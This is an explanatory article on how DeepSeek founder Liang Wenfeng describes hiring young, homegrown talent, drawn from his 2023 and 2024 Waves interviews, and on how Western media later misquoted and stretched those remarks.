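# Liang Wenfeng on DeepSeek's homegrown team and how he hires

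## May 2023: hiring for ability over experience

Liang Wenfeng, born in Guangdong province in 1985, is the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025, when its R1 model matched leading American models on several tests of reasoning. Much of the curiosity that followed was about its staff. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai news magazine, described nearly all of them as having studied and gained their experience in China.

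Liang has rarely explained how he chooses people. According to Zhao (2025), in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, he had given interviews to only one outlet up to January 2025, Waves (暗涌, or Anyong), a publication of the Chinese technology news company 36Kr. Waves ran the first interview on 23 May 2023 and the second on 17 July 2024. These are his main public statements on hiring, and the Western press drew on them heavily in 2025.

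### A homegrown hedge fund

Discussions of Chinese scientific talent often distinguish returnees, who studied or worked abroad and came back, from homegrown researchers, who have studied and worked only in China. Liang is homegrown. Xinmin Weekly notes that he never studied overseas and calls him purely domestic. He earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, finishing in 2010 with a master's thesis on tracking moving objects with a cheap camera.

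According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), by Yu Lili (于丽丽), the reporter who wrote up the first Waves interview, Liang then passed up the usual programmer's job at a big company. He moved into a cheap rented place in Chengdu and tried to apply AI to one field after another, mostly without success, until finance worked. Meanwhile, a friend who later founded the drone maker DJI had tried to recruit him to build flying machines. *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek…* (Lazarus, 2025) recounts that Liang opened his first investment firm, Jacobi, in 2013 and founded High-Flyer (幻方) with several university friends two years later. High-Flyer is a quantitative hedge fund, which means that it chooses trades using computer models fitted to market data rather than a manager's judgment.

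High-Flyer grew very fast. In August 2021 the money it managed passed 100 billion yuan, roughly 15 billion dollars at the time, and the industry counted it among the four leading Chinese quantitative funds, with Ubiquant, Minghong and Lingjun. High-Flyer stood out in that group for its lack of foreign training. Quantitative trading came to China from the United States, and 于 writes that almost every other top fund had founders who had worked for American or European hedge funds. Ubiquant's two founders came from WorldQuant, an American firm. Minghong's founder had a physics doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania and had worked at Millennium, a large New York fund. So before Liang hired any AI researchers for DeepSeek, he had already built a homegrown firm in an industry whose leaders had mostly learned the business from Western employers, and he argued from that experience when Waves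 asked him about staff.

High-Flyer also bought more computing power than trading required. It set up an AI company in 2019 and built a supercomputer, Firefly I, with 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) for about 200 million yuan. Firefly II followed two years later. It cost a billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. By one Chinese outlet's count, at most five companies in China owned more than 10,000 GPUs in the spring of 2023. Liang told Waves that a few GPUs would have been enough for investing alone, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do.

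High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it was moving into large models, and in May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. Liang said the work had no direct connection with finance and so needed its own company. The aim was artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human ability, and he said he could probably find no commercial reason to pursue it. Lazarus gives a less romantic account, in which regulators were squeezing quantitative funds and High-Flyer turned to a field the Chinese state favoured. Liang did not mention regulators. But the big chip purchases date from 2021 and earlier, and he said recruiting began at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT took off, so his version explains at least some of the sequence well.

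### What Liang said about experience

When the interviewer turned to staff and asked how recruitment was going, Liang said that DeepSeek had an initial team but still needed more people, and that some staff were on loan from High-Flyer to cover the shortage. In May 2023 DeepSeek was a start-up that had not released a model, so the remarks that follow describe how Liang planned to hire for it, based on how he had hired for a hedge fund.

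Liang was then asked whether he would poach talent overseas, since some investors thought the right people might exist only in the AI labs of giants such as OpenAI and Facebook. He said that it is right to look for people with ready experience for short-term goals, but that over a longer period experience matters less, and basic ability, creativity and love of the work matter more. He concluded, in Zhao's translation, "From this perspective, there are plenty of suitable candidates in China."

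The opening words of that sentence carry a good deal of weight. Liang did not claim that China had many people who had already trained frontier models, and his concession about short-term goals rather suggests that he thought it did not. His claim was that the pool at home looks large once an employer stops asking for that experience. He also never said that he would refuse to hire from abroad. And the Chinese phrase he used for the candidates (国内, "within the country") says where they are, with no word on where they studied. A returnee living in Beijing would qualify. The answer is evidence that Liang expected to find his people in China, which is a weaker thing than a preference for the homegrown, let alone a rule. (The stronger-sounding remark, that his team had no "wizards" and was all local, comes from the interview of July 2024.)

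Asked why experience should matter less, Liang said that High-Flyer's principle was to recruit for ability, not experience. He said that having done a job before does not show that a person can do it, and that "our core technical positions" went mainly to new graduates and people one or two years out of university. Fortune (2025) later quoted this part of the conversation as his policy for DeepSeek, although in context he was describing High-Flyer. The description may well have been true of DeepSeek's first recruits too, but DeepSeek was still borrowing staff from its parent and had hardly settled who its core people were.

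The interviewer then asked whether experience was an obstacle to innovation, and Liang gave his one real argument. He said that an experienced person will say without thinking that a task should be done in a certain way. An inexperienced person has to work the problem out over repeated attempts, and ends up with a solution that fits the current situation.

This reasoning depends on how fast the field is changing. A veteran's quick answer is usually right in a field that stands still, and a novice wastes months rediscovering it, but once the field has moved, that answer may be out of date and the veteran may not notice. Liang plainly thought AI in 2023 was a field that had moved. Later in the interview he applied the same idea to companies, saying that large firms easily let past experience and inertia constrain them, and that new companies would come out of the new wave of AI for this reason.

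Liang had offered better support for his view earlier, while talking about competition. He said that language models all rested on published papers and code, so both big companies and start-ups would have their own by 2024 at the latest. If that is so, an able graduate can read most of what an OpenAI veteran knows, and the veteran's head start is short. But the papers leave out practical knowledge, such as how to keep a very large training run from going wrong. People carry that knowledge from job to job, and an employer who does without it will make expensive mistakes. Liang accepted the expense. He said that innovation is expensive, inefficient and sometimes wasteful, and that research needs more computing power than copying does because it involves many experiments and comparisons.

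### The salespeople, and the conditions

Liang gave High-Flyer's sales team as an example. Its two main salespeople were new to the trade and had no contacts when they joined. One had exported German machinery, and the other had written back-end software for a brokerage. Liang said High-Flyer was now perhaps the only large private fund able to focus on selling directly to investors, which leaves more profit because there are no middlemen. Many rivals had tried to copy this, he said, but none had succeeded.

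The example is slightly odd, because it concerns only two people, one of whom already knew a brokerage from the inside, and selling a fund has little in common with designing a language model. It is useful because of Liang's answer when the interviewer asked why the imitators had failed. He said that hiring this way is not enough by itself and has to match the company's culture and management. "They" (he seems to have meant the two salespeople) got nothing done in their first year and began to get results only in the second. An ordinary employer would have let them go. High-Flyer kept them because it had no KPIs, the numerical targets by which companies grade their staff. It encouraged the two to widen their circle and become people whom clients trusted, and did not start out by counting a salesperson's orders and working out a commission.

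Liang's other conditions were looser, and he stated them as general views on running an innovative organisation. He said new people should be given important work and left to do it without interference. He wanted as little management as possible, so that people had room for trial and error, because he thought innovation mostly arises by itself and can't be scheduled or taught. Asked how he kept everyone moving in the same direction, he said that High-Flyer hired people who shared its values and then relied on culture. The company didn't put that culture in writing, because he thought doing so would get in the way of innovation. Staff learned it from how managers made decisions.

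These conditions make the policy much more expensive than "hire graduates" sounds. An employer has to support people through a year or more without results and let them spend money on attempts that fail. Liang said that labour costs at High-Flyer were not low. A rich hedge fund that answered to no outside investor for its AI budget could afford to work this way. He said the venture capitalists he had spoken to wanted their money back sooner, and he found it hard to raise funds from them.

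Liang also said, "We don't intentionally avoid people with experience," adding that ability was the point. Later retellings have tended to omit this qualification. High-Flyer's conduct supports it. Its investment and research staff in 2021 included senior researchers and veterans of the big internet companies, and in the month of the interview a court ruled in its favour after a rival fund, Shanghai Ruitian, had sued it for hiring away an employee. In February 2025, Xinmin Weekly reported that DeepSeek had an unwritten rule of rejecting anyone with more than eight years' experience and taking people with more than five only if they were exceptional. The magazine gave no source for the rule, which is much harsher than anything Liang told Waves in 2023. The rule also doesn't fit DeepSeek's later recruiting. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026)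 reported that in September 2026 the company advertised about 150 posts for engineers with two to ten years of experience. None of those posts was in research, which is compatible with Liang's 2023 argument, since that argument would favour existing experience where the work is well understood and the need is immediate.

### Does High-Flyer's success support the rule?

Liang cited High-Flyer as evidence. Its core team, himself included, had started with no experience of quantitative trading, and within a few years the firm was at the top of the industry. When the interviewer asked whether the hiring rule was one of the secrets of that rise, Liang said he could not call it the secret, only part of the culture. Yu reports that people inside High-Flyer attributed its growth to choosing inexperienced people with potential and to an organisation that let them innovate, but suggests that the crucial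 secret may have been Liang.

His caution was justified, because the comparison with other top funds in the interview gives no reason to think inexperience is an advantage. High-Flyer shows that a team without foreign training or previous experience can reach the top of a demanding technical business, which many people in that business would have doubted. But Ubiquant and Minghong also reached the top, under founders who had the experience that High-Flyer lacked.

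There are also simpler explanations for High-Flyer's profits. Lazarus cites the *New York Times*'s view that the firm profited from the impulsive trading of the small investors who dominate China's stock market, an opportunity open to any competent fund. High-Flyer's record by 2023 was also more mixed than the interviewer's question implied. At the end of 2021 it had apologised to clients after more than a hundred of its products lost over a tenth of their value. It attributed the losses to badly timed trades by its models and to having grown too quickly.

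Computing power is a second reason it is difficult to credit the hiring rule, and probably a bigger one in DeepSeek's case. Graduates with free use of thousands of A100s can try things that graduates elsewhere cannot, but experienced researchers could also try them if they had the same machines. Judging the rule would require comparing the two kinds of recruit with the same chips and the same freedom, and Liang described no such case.

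Selection may also explain the team's success, because High-Flyer's recruits were inexperienced but far from ordinary. The 2021 staff included gold medallists from the international science olympiads, and the fund had offered deep-learning scientists up to two million yuan a year. A firm that picks the ablest graduates in a country of China's size and pays them that well may do very well whether or not inexperience is an advantage. Liang's own account is consistent with this, since he said he selected for ability. He told Waves that DeepSeek's recruits had to have passion and solid basic skills, and that people with the passion were often looking for an employer like him at the same time. He did not explain how High-Flyer recognised potential in somebody with no record, though he raised the question himself as an example of what other companies could not directly imitate.

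## July 2024: "no wizards" and an all-local team

In May 2024, a year after the first interview, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, an open-source language model. It charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to run the model. Waves (暗涌) put this at about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's. Zhipu AI cut a price five days later, ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said he had not expected people to be so sensitive about price. DeepSeek had set its price by adding a small profit to its costs, while the big companies, whose costs were much higher, were now selling at a loss.

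Waves interviewed Liang again to find out how DeepSeek had done it. Most of the interview is about strategy, and only a few answers are about staff.

### What Clark wrote and what Liang denied

The interviewer brought up DeepSeek's staff by citing Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic and former policy director at OpenAI. Clark had reviewed V2 in issue 372 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, on 13 May. One passage dealt with CUDA, the software programmers use to control Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's engineers had written their own faster CUDA routines, including some for communication between chips, and Clark explained to lay readers that the company had hired "some of those inscrutable wizards who can deeply understand CUDA".

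This is a joke about a type of programmer, and any company that trains large models needs a few of them. Clark did praise the team, writing that it deeply understood the infrastructure needed to train ambitious models, but he was judging from the research paper and did not discuss who was on the team.

Waves turned the phrase into 一批高深莫测的奇才, roughly "a group of unfathomable geniuses", and left out CUDA. Clark had also written that "Made in China" would be a thing for AI models, as it was for electric cars and drones, which Waves turned into a prediction that Chinese models would be a force nobody could ignore. So Liang was asked about, and rejected, a judgment of his whole staff that Clark had never made.

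Translators then had to put the Chinese back into English. ChinaTalk's annotated translation, *Deepseek*, renders the same Chinese words as "unfathomable geniuses" in the introduction and "inscrutable wizards" in the question. Cosmia Nebula, who translated both of 于's interviews, found the original newsletter and restored the mention of CUDA in the introduction, but not in the question. KrASIA printed "unfathomable geniuses" as Clark's own words and applied them to the team behind DeepSeek-V3, a model released seven months after he wrote. An English reader who sees "wizards" in the question will naturally assume that Liang was contradicting Clark.

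Liang never denied employing people who understand CUDA, and DeepSeek plainly had some. A Chinese report carried by Wenxuecity (2025) named Zhao Chenggang as the engineer responsible for the systems on which DeepSeek trains and runs its models. Zhao sounds very like one of Clark's "wizards", since he had won the world student supercomputing championship three times with Tsinghua University's team and had interned at Nvidia.

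### Who built V2

Liang answered, in literal translation, that there were no unfathomable geniuses. The people behind V2 were all new graduates of top universities, fourth- or fifth-year doctoral interns, and young people only a few years out of university.

The two fullest English versions differ slightly from the Chinese. ChinaTalk has "mostly fresh graduates" where the original has 都是 ("all"), and Cosmia Nebula's "There weren't a lot of deep wizards" softens a flat denial. Both also leave out the word for interns (实习生), which changes the meaning more. ChinaTalk's "PhD candidates in their fourth or fifth year" could be read as ordinary employees finishing their theses, but Liang was saying that part of the team were student interns. A third translation, The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), does mention the interns.

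Internships may also help DeepSeek judge the potential of somebody with no record, a problem Liang raised in 2023 and left open. A company that takes doctoral students as interns can watch them work for months before offering them a job. Liang did not make this connection, but at least one career fits it. Wenxuecity reported that Dai Damai worked on every generation of DeepSeek model from the first to V3. The Korea Times' *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'* (2025), a reprint from the *South China Morning Post*, described him in January 2025 as fresh from a doctorate at Peking University. He must have been a student for much of the time he worked on those models.

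Liang named no university in either interview. The names came from reporters who had looked into the staff. On 22 January 2025 Wenxuecity reported, without attributing it to Liang, that DeepSeek's engineers and researchers came almost entirely from Tsinghua, Peking, Sun Yat-sen, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and other leading Chinese universities. The same week, WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* named Peking and Tsinghua in a passage that begins "According to Liang", but the two names may have come from QBitAI, a Chinese technology publication that the next sentence cites on the students' papers and prizes. They are accurate enough as examples, but Liang's "top universities" covers more than the two most famous.

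The interviewer then said that many companies were set on recruiting abroad, and asked where DeepSeek's people came from. Liang replied that the V2 model had nobody who had come back from overseas (没有海外回来的人) and that they were all local (都是本土的). He was describing only the team behind V2, and did not extend the claim to the whole company or present it as a rule for later hiring. The China Academy translated the whole answer as "V2 was built entirely by domestic talent", which leaves out the claim that nobody had come back from overseas, the part someone could check against a list of CVs.

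Even the precise half leaves some doubt about who counts as having been overseas. A foreign degree would surely count, but a term as a visiting student might not. Since the question was about poaching, Liang may have been thinking mainly of people hired from foreign labs. "Local" people can also have worked for foreign companies without leaving China. Wu Yu, who led the group that refines DeepSeek's models after their initial training, had come from Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Wenxuecity said only that returnees were rare among DeepSeek's staff of fewer than 140. Zegart and Johnston (2025) later studied the researchers' careers directly in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*.

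The question had included a common opinion that the top 50 people in the field might not be working for Chinese companies. Liang said they might not be in China at all, and added that "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves", in ChinaTalk's wording. The "perhaps" (也许) made this a hope, but Wenxuecity quoted the sentence in Chinese without it, and The China Academy has "we aim to cultivate our own". In 2023 Liang had said that China had plenty of suitable candidates. He now allowed that the very best might be elsewhere and that DeepSeek would have to produce their equals.

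Later in the interview, Liang said that top talent in China was underestimated, because so little "hardcore innovation" happened there that able people had no chance to be recognised. He also said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise a high density of talent. Both remarks are slightly at odds with "no wizards", and a team drawn from top universities has already passed through severe selection. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, notes that Liang habitually describes his goals as enormous and himself and his company as small, and counts the "no wizards" answer as an example. The phrase probably means that V2 had no established stars, since it would be hard to believe that the team was ordinary.

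### No fixed roles and no cap on chips

Waves suggested that DeepSeek's loose management must depend on hiring self-motivated people. Liang said the standard for hiring had always been passion and curiosity. As a result, many of the staff had unusual backgrounds, and many wanted to do research far more than they cared about money. He did not mention basic skills, which he had listed beside passion in 2023, though recruiting at top universities presumably ensures most of those.

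DeepSeek does not divide up the work in advance. Liang said people bring their own ideas and pull in colleagues to discuss problems they run into. Anyone can use any number of chips in the training cluster without approval. They can also enlist any colleague who is interested, because there are no ranks or departments to get past. When an idea shows potential, the company assigns resources to it.

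Liang called this arrangement entirely bottom-up, but the last step isn't, because someone has to decide which ideas show potential. He did not say who. The decision matters a good deal because DeepSeek is short of chips. Liang said in the same interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Free access to chips can work for small experiments, but a full training run occupies a large part of a cluster for weeks, so two researchers cannot both do one at the same time.

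According to Waves, Liang spends his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions like any other researcher, and people who know him said he could outdo front-line researchers on detail. A former employee quoted by The Korea Times considered him more like a mentor than a boss, because he made suggestions instead of giving orders. The employee recalled that these suggestions often worked. New graduates probably still find it fairly hard to ignore suggestions from a founder who is usually right.

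The interviewer had noticed meeting rooms with doors on both sides, which staff said was to leave room for chance, and asked whether innovation was largely accidental. Liang answered that it was first a matter of belief. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, Chinese investors and big companies thought the gap was too wide and turned to applications. Innovation needs confidence, he said, and young people tend to have more of it. This gave him a reason to hire them besides their lack of old habits, because they were more willing to try what others thought a Chinese company couldn't do.

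### How one researcher's idea became MLA

Liang's one detailed example of the system was multi-head latent attention (MLA), the part of V2 that did most to make it cheap to run for many users at once.

A language model produces text one token at a time. It chooses each one using attention, a mechanism that weights all the earlier tokens by relevance. Each earlier token has a "key", which the model uses to measure relevance, and a "value", which carries the content. The model stores these in the chip's memory to avoid recomputing them at every step, so the store grows as the text gets longer. Standard multi-head attention makes many comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and stores a separate key and value for each head. With *h* heads and vectors of length *d*, every token takes up 2 × *h* × *d* stored numbers in each layer of the model. When many people are holding long conversations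 with a model, this memory often runs out before the chip's computing capacity does.

According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), MLA shrinks the store by compressing the keys and values into a compact shared form, keeping only that, and reconstructing what each head needs with a small extra calculation. Waves reported that MLA uses 5 to 13 per cent as much memory as the standard design. At that rate, the space that once held one conversation would hold about 8 to 20 of the same length. DeepSeek's paper, as quoted by Clark, reported better performance than standard attention despite the compression. V2 also reduces calculation through its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 21 billion of the model's 236 billion parameters for any given token.

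Liang confirmed what the interviewer had heard, that MLA began with a young researcher's personal interest. He said the researcher had been summarising the main patterns in how attention designs had changed, and suddenly had the idea of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team to develop the idea, and getting it to work took several months.

Liang did not name the researcher. The Korea Times reported that DeepSeek credits two people, Gao Huazuo and Zeng Wangding, with key innovations in MLA, but it did not say who had the first idea. Gao graduated in physics from Peking University in 2017, and Zeng began a master's at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in 2021. The newspaper said that most Chinese AI start-ups preferred established researchers or people with computer science doctorates from abroad. Gao's and Zeng's backgrounds also support the suspicion that "no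 wizards" was modest. Wenxuecity adds that Gao had won a first prize in the national physics competition for schools, and Zeng a second prize in the national mathematics competition for university students.

The story supports what Liang said about organisation better than it supports his earlier praise of novices who do not know the usual answer. MLA was a real invention, but the young researcher behind it knew the field's history well and started by studying existing attention designs. There were several by then, although one AI researcher told Waves that hardly anyone had successfully modified attention since its invention. Noam Shazeer of Google had proposed in 2019 that all the heads share one key and one value, and Llama 3 uses a milder version of this. The figure of 5 to 13 per cent compares MLA with the original design, so its advantage over what rivals were using in 2024 was smaller.

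Liang readily acknowledged that much of that history was Western. He called V2 quite ordinary among the innovations made every day in the United States, and said it had surprised Silicon Valley only because a Chinese company was contributing. Chinese firms had grown used to better hardware and software falling from the sky, in his phrase, when generations of people in Western-led technical communities had worked to create them. He credited the same communities with Nvidia's lead. He also estimated that the best Chinese work needed four times the computing power of the best foreign work, with a factor of two due to differences in model design and training and another factor of two because it learned less from its data. "All local" therefore described only V2's staff. The model was a variant of the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips.

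### The team as DeepSeek's moat

DeepSeek had published MLA for anyone to use, and the interviewer asked what its moat (lasting protection against competitors) was. Liang said that secrecy protects a disruptive technology only briefly, and that even OpenAI could not use it to stop others from catching up. He said that DeepSeek placed its value in its team, and that its moat was its people growing through the work, building up know-how, and forming an organisation and culture able to innovate.

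For the same reason, Liang thought DeepSeek lost little by publishing its work. He said that technical people find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that a company that gives its work away becomes more attractive to them. Open source was therefore partly a way to recruit. When Waves asked how a company that avoided publicity and did not raise money could be the first choice for people in the field, Liang said the strongest attraction for top talent was the chance to solve the hardest problems in the world.

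But know-how built up over years of work is experience, which Liang had played down in 2023. The two positions are compatible if what matters is where people gained their experience, since DeepSeek's staff learn from methods that nobody else has tried. That would also make their experience valuable to competitors, who can hire them. Liang said that technology has no secrets, but that copying it is slow because a rival has to organise a team and catch up with the next generation. A rival could do this faster by hiring from DeepSeek. In December 2024 Chinese media reported that Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, had offered ten million yuan a year to Luo Fuli, who had joined High-Flyer in 2022 and worked on DeepSeek's models.

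## January 2025 onwards: how Western media quoted and read him

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, and editors wanted to know about Liang, a founder few of their readers had heard of. WIRED sent DeepSeek several inquiries and got no reply, and Reuters and Fortune asked for interviews without success. So reporters went back to his two Waves interviews, which were then six and twenty months old. English readers heard little more from him until 2026, when a record of his conversation with investors on 20 May became public, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*.

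ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had translated the July 2024 interview late that year. Its editors told readers that the interview would show how Liang used young domestic talent "far better than other labs that have splurged on returnees", a comparison he never made. On 27 January 2025 The China Academy published its own version, with the heading "Built Entirely by Homegrown Talent" above his answers about the V2 team. Ma's (2025) *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, in Fortune, quoted from this version the same day. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published Zhao's excerpts from both interviews, with the Chinese beside the English. Some readers went to the original. The Basis Point's *How DeepSeek CEO Liang Wenfeng differs from Sam Altman & Mark Zuckerberg* credited Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* with first linking to the July interview, and suggested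 that anyone who found the page in Chinese could "just translate" it.

ChinaTalk and The China Academy translated only the 2024 interview, so the 2023 remarks on experience circulated largely as excerpts, without the questions that had prompted them. This probably explains some of the ways they were later quoted and read.

### What changed in quotation

Liang was talking about High-Flyer when he said in 2023 that "our core technical positions" went mainly to recent graduates. The *South China Morning Post* applied the remark to DeepSeek's developers before R1 came out, and a WIRED article by Zeyi Yang used it to explain how Liang had put together DeepSeek's research team.

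Yang also wrote that Liang thought students were better suited to costly, low-profit research, and quoted him saying that most people, when young, can devote themselves to a mission without thinking of gain. 于 had asked Liang whether madness driven by curiosity could last forever, and he replied that not everyone can be mad for a lifetime, but most people can be when young. Neither the question nor the answer mentioned students or hiring.

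Liang's description of the V2 team, all local and with nobody back from overseas, was repeated more widely. On 27 January, Fortune reported him as saying that most of his top researchers were fresh graduates of top Chinese universities, but did not mention V2 or the doctoral interns. The Korea Times presented his remarks as describing whom "the firm" recruits, then discussed the R1 paper's authors. By 10 February, the *New York Times* article *What DeepSeek's Success Tells Us About China's Ability to Nurture Talent* (2025) had reported that DeepSeek's core developers and scientists "all attended university in China, according to the company's founder". A syndicated version, The Star's *Brainpower or state control?* (2025), also cited Liang in describing the core team as "entirely educated in China". The media scholar Wanning Sun made the broadest claim, writing in *What does the man behind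 DeepSeek want?* (2025) that "none of his team members have studied overseas".

These versions may have described DeepSeek almost accurately, since Chinese reporters had separately found that returnees were rare there. But they credit Liang with a claim about the whole company in 2025, when he had spoken about one team in mid-2024. His claim would still be true if DeepSeek had later hired a dozen returnees to work on R1. The *New York Times* wording is also looser than his, because it would fit someone with a first degree from Tsinghua and a doctorate from Stanford.

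Reports also dropped Liang's hedges. BBC News left out his "perhaps" about training people to match the world's top 50 and quoted him as saying that "we can build people like that here". Sun reported that Liang was confident his team included many of the top 50 in China, but he had been talking about the world's top 50 and made no such claim about China's.

In other cases, the media reported Liang's words fairly accurately but applied them to a different subject. The *New York Times* ended its article by suggesting that the government might best help China's AI workforce by getting out of the way, and followed this with Liang's remark that innovation needs as little intervention and management as possible. He was talking about bosses, in answer to a question about how to build an innovative organisation. Reuters, in a report of 28 January that Fidelity carried as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng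 puts focus on Chinese innovation*, quoted him as saying that a company that publishes its work "will have soft power". Other translators use "cultural attraction". Liang meant that programmers admire such a company, but "soft power" is a diplomatic term for the influence of states.

At least one popular quotation has no visible source. In *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, Tan quotes Liang as saying that real innovation often comes from people "who don't have baggage", and that DeepSeek does not need people used to finding answers through experience. The passage appears in neither Waves interview. The closest match is his July 2024 remark that big companies' profitable businesses are a burden. The quotation is also hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that High-Flyer did not deliberately avoid experienced people.

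### The humanities majors

In *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang*, published in Fortune on 31 January, Burleigh (2025) wrote that Liang was looking to "Gen Z and humanities majors to spearhead his revolutionary AI" and had been open about putting "literary buffs" on the engineering teams. In support, Burleigh quoted Liang only as saying that everyone has a "unique journey" and brings their own ideas, so there is no need to push them.

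Liang said this in July 2024 while explaining why DeepSeek does not assign roles in advance. Yu had asked whether research as uncertain as the company's needed more control from above. Cosmia Nebula's translation has "growth experience" where Burleigh's has "journey", and neither phrase refers to what anyone studied. Liang does not mention the humanities in his answers about hiring in either interview.

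The claim grew as other outlets took it up. Business Standard, summarising Fortune, wrote that Liang had "openly advocated" putting literature enthusiasts on engineering teams. The *New York Times*, which may have had its own source, reported that he "has described hiring humanities graduates". Asianet Newsable printed a complete quotation, which Waves never published, in which Liang praises the "diverse perspectives" of people with an academic grounding in the humanities.

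Silicon UK's *At DeepSeek, Liberal Arts Graduates Give AI Human Touch*, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, described a group of "data omniscients" at DeepSeek who gather knowledge of history, culture, literature and science to train its models. Wang Zihan, a former employee, said in a February 2025 webinar that the group's members typically had backgrounds in literature and social science. Another former employee, Zheng Size, wrote that graduates in Chinese language and literature had greatly improved the models' Chinese by choosing training data carefully. KrASIA reported that many recruits had no background in computer science, though one of its examples was a physicist.

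Burleigh cited none of this, and Wang's webinar came after the article. The claim most likely came from a similar earlier report, combined with Liang's remark that many of his staff had unusual backgrounds. DeepSeek does employ humanities graduates, and their work on data seems to have been valuable. But that account comes from former employees, and selecting a model's training texts is far from spearheading its design. Silicon UK also mentioned a post attributed to Liang that DeepSeek's model had written, so words falsely attributed to him were circulating by then.

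### Proof that China can train its own

Many commentators judged Chinese education by the team. *DeepSeek demonstrates strengthen of China's homegrown innovation* (2025), an opinion piece in the state newspaper Global Times, noted that nearly all the engineers and researchers had studied at Chinese universities and that their average age was about 28. It called this a profound shift in global innovation. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, credited fierce competition in Chinese schools and warned that the United States would lose its lead unless it reformed its schools. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, was speaking more broadly about China's ability to make advanced breakthroughs when he told Fortune in March that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong".

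The strongest objection to the educational reading is that its evidence predates DeepSeek. The *New York Times* cited figures from MacroPolo, a Chicago research group, according to which nearly half of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China and about 18 per cent in the United States. Most of them worked in America. Those figures already showed that China could educate such people, at least as undergraduates. DeepSeek's novelty was to keep some of them in China and give them frontier research to do. MacroPolo's founder, Damien Ma, thought more would stay, partly because Washington had made visas harder to get in fields such as AI. He thought graduates who could not leave would start companies or join Chinese ones.

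A company of fewer than 140 people is also limited evidence about a whole education system. China had added more than 2,300 undergraduate programmes in AI since 2018, and Ma acknowledged that not all of them produced top people. DeepSeek recruited from a handful of the best universities. Yiran Chen, a professor of computer engineering at Duke University, saw no big gap between the two countries in AI education and said that "the constraint is really from other parts".

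### A lesson for managers

Fortune treated Liang mainly as an unusual boss. Burleigh contrasted him with Silicon Valley executives who keep hierarchies and poach star engineers. Tan, a doctoral candidate at MIT and former software engineer, made a more careful argument by comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese companies. Many of them expect staff to work nine to nine, six days a week, file weekly or even daily reports, and compete with colleagues in rankings. Tan argued that such methods suited the years when firms raced to sign up users, but that they stifle research. In Tan's view, DeepSeek overtook richer rivals because it gave young people autonomy.

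Tan's claim that DeepSeek passes over anyone with more than eight years' experience comes from a headhunter who had worked with the company and spoke to a Chinese outlet. The same remark is probably the source of the "unwritten rule" in Xinmin Weekly, but a recruiter's impression is weaker evidence than a company rule. Tan also wrote that DeepSeek is known to reject people who have won anything less than gold in programming or mathematics contests, but Zeng Wangding, one of the two researchers credited with MLA, had a second prize.

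In a note on the MLA story, ChinaTalk's editor Jordan Schneider suggested why hiring young people might work in AI in particular. He argued that finding better algorithms is fundamentally different from advancing chip manufacture, where an engineer needs a doctorate and years in the industry to be really useful. In AI, a sharp and hungry person in their twenties can push the field forward. He compared the inventor of MLA with Alec Radford, who did early work on OpenAI's GPT models, and with Sholto Douglas, whom a colleague in the field called one of the most important people behind Google's Gemini after only a year and a half in AI. In a second note, added to Tan's article, ChinaTalk argued that Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC had depended on hiring veterans from TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, whereas much AI experience predated the Transformer and was worth less.

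This is a better argument for hiring novices than any Liang gave, because it explains why the policy might succeed in AI and fail elsewhere, but it covers only part of the work. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, told WIRED that DeepSeek had combined a "battery of engineering tricks", including custom communication between chips, and that many of them were not new ideas. Getting these techniques to work together takes a skill closer to the chipmaker's. Radford and Douglas were also chosen as examples because they succeeded, and both worked in laboratories with plenty of experienced colleagues and computers. The two also make Burleigh's contrast with Silicon Valley look doubtful. Tan noted that OpenAI, too, had only about 150 employees in 2019 and no clear commercial plan.

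The most serious rival explanation for R1 is computing power and the money to buy it. DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 A100 chips. ChinaTalk relayed chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that the company had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. Lazarus reported that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, accused DeepSeek of using advanced chips in breach of American export rules, and that Elon Musk agreed. OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had trained its chatbot using OpenAI's model, in which case some of R1's ability would have come from researchers in San Francisco.

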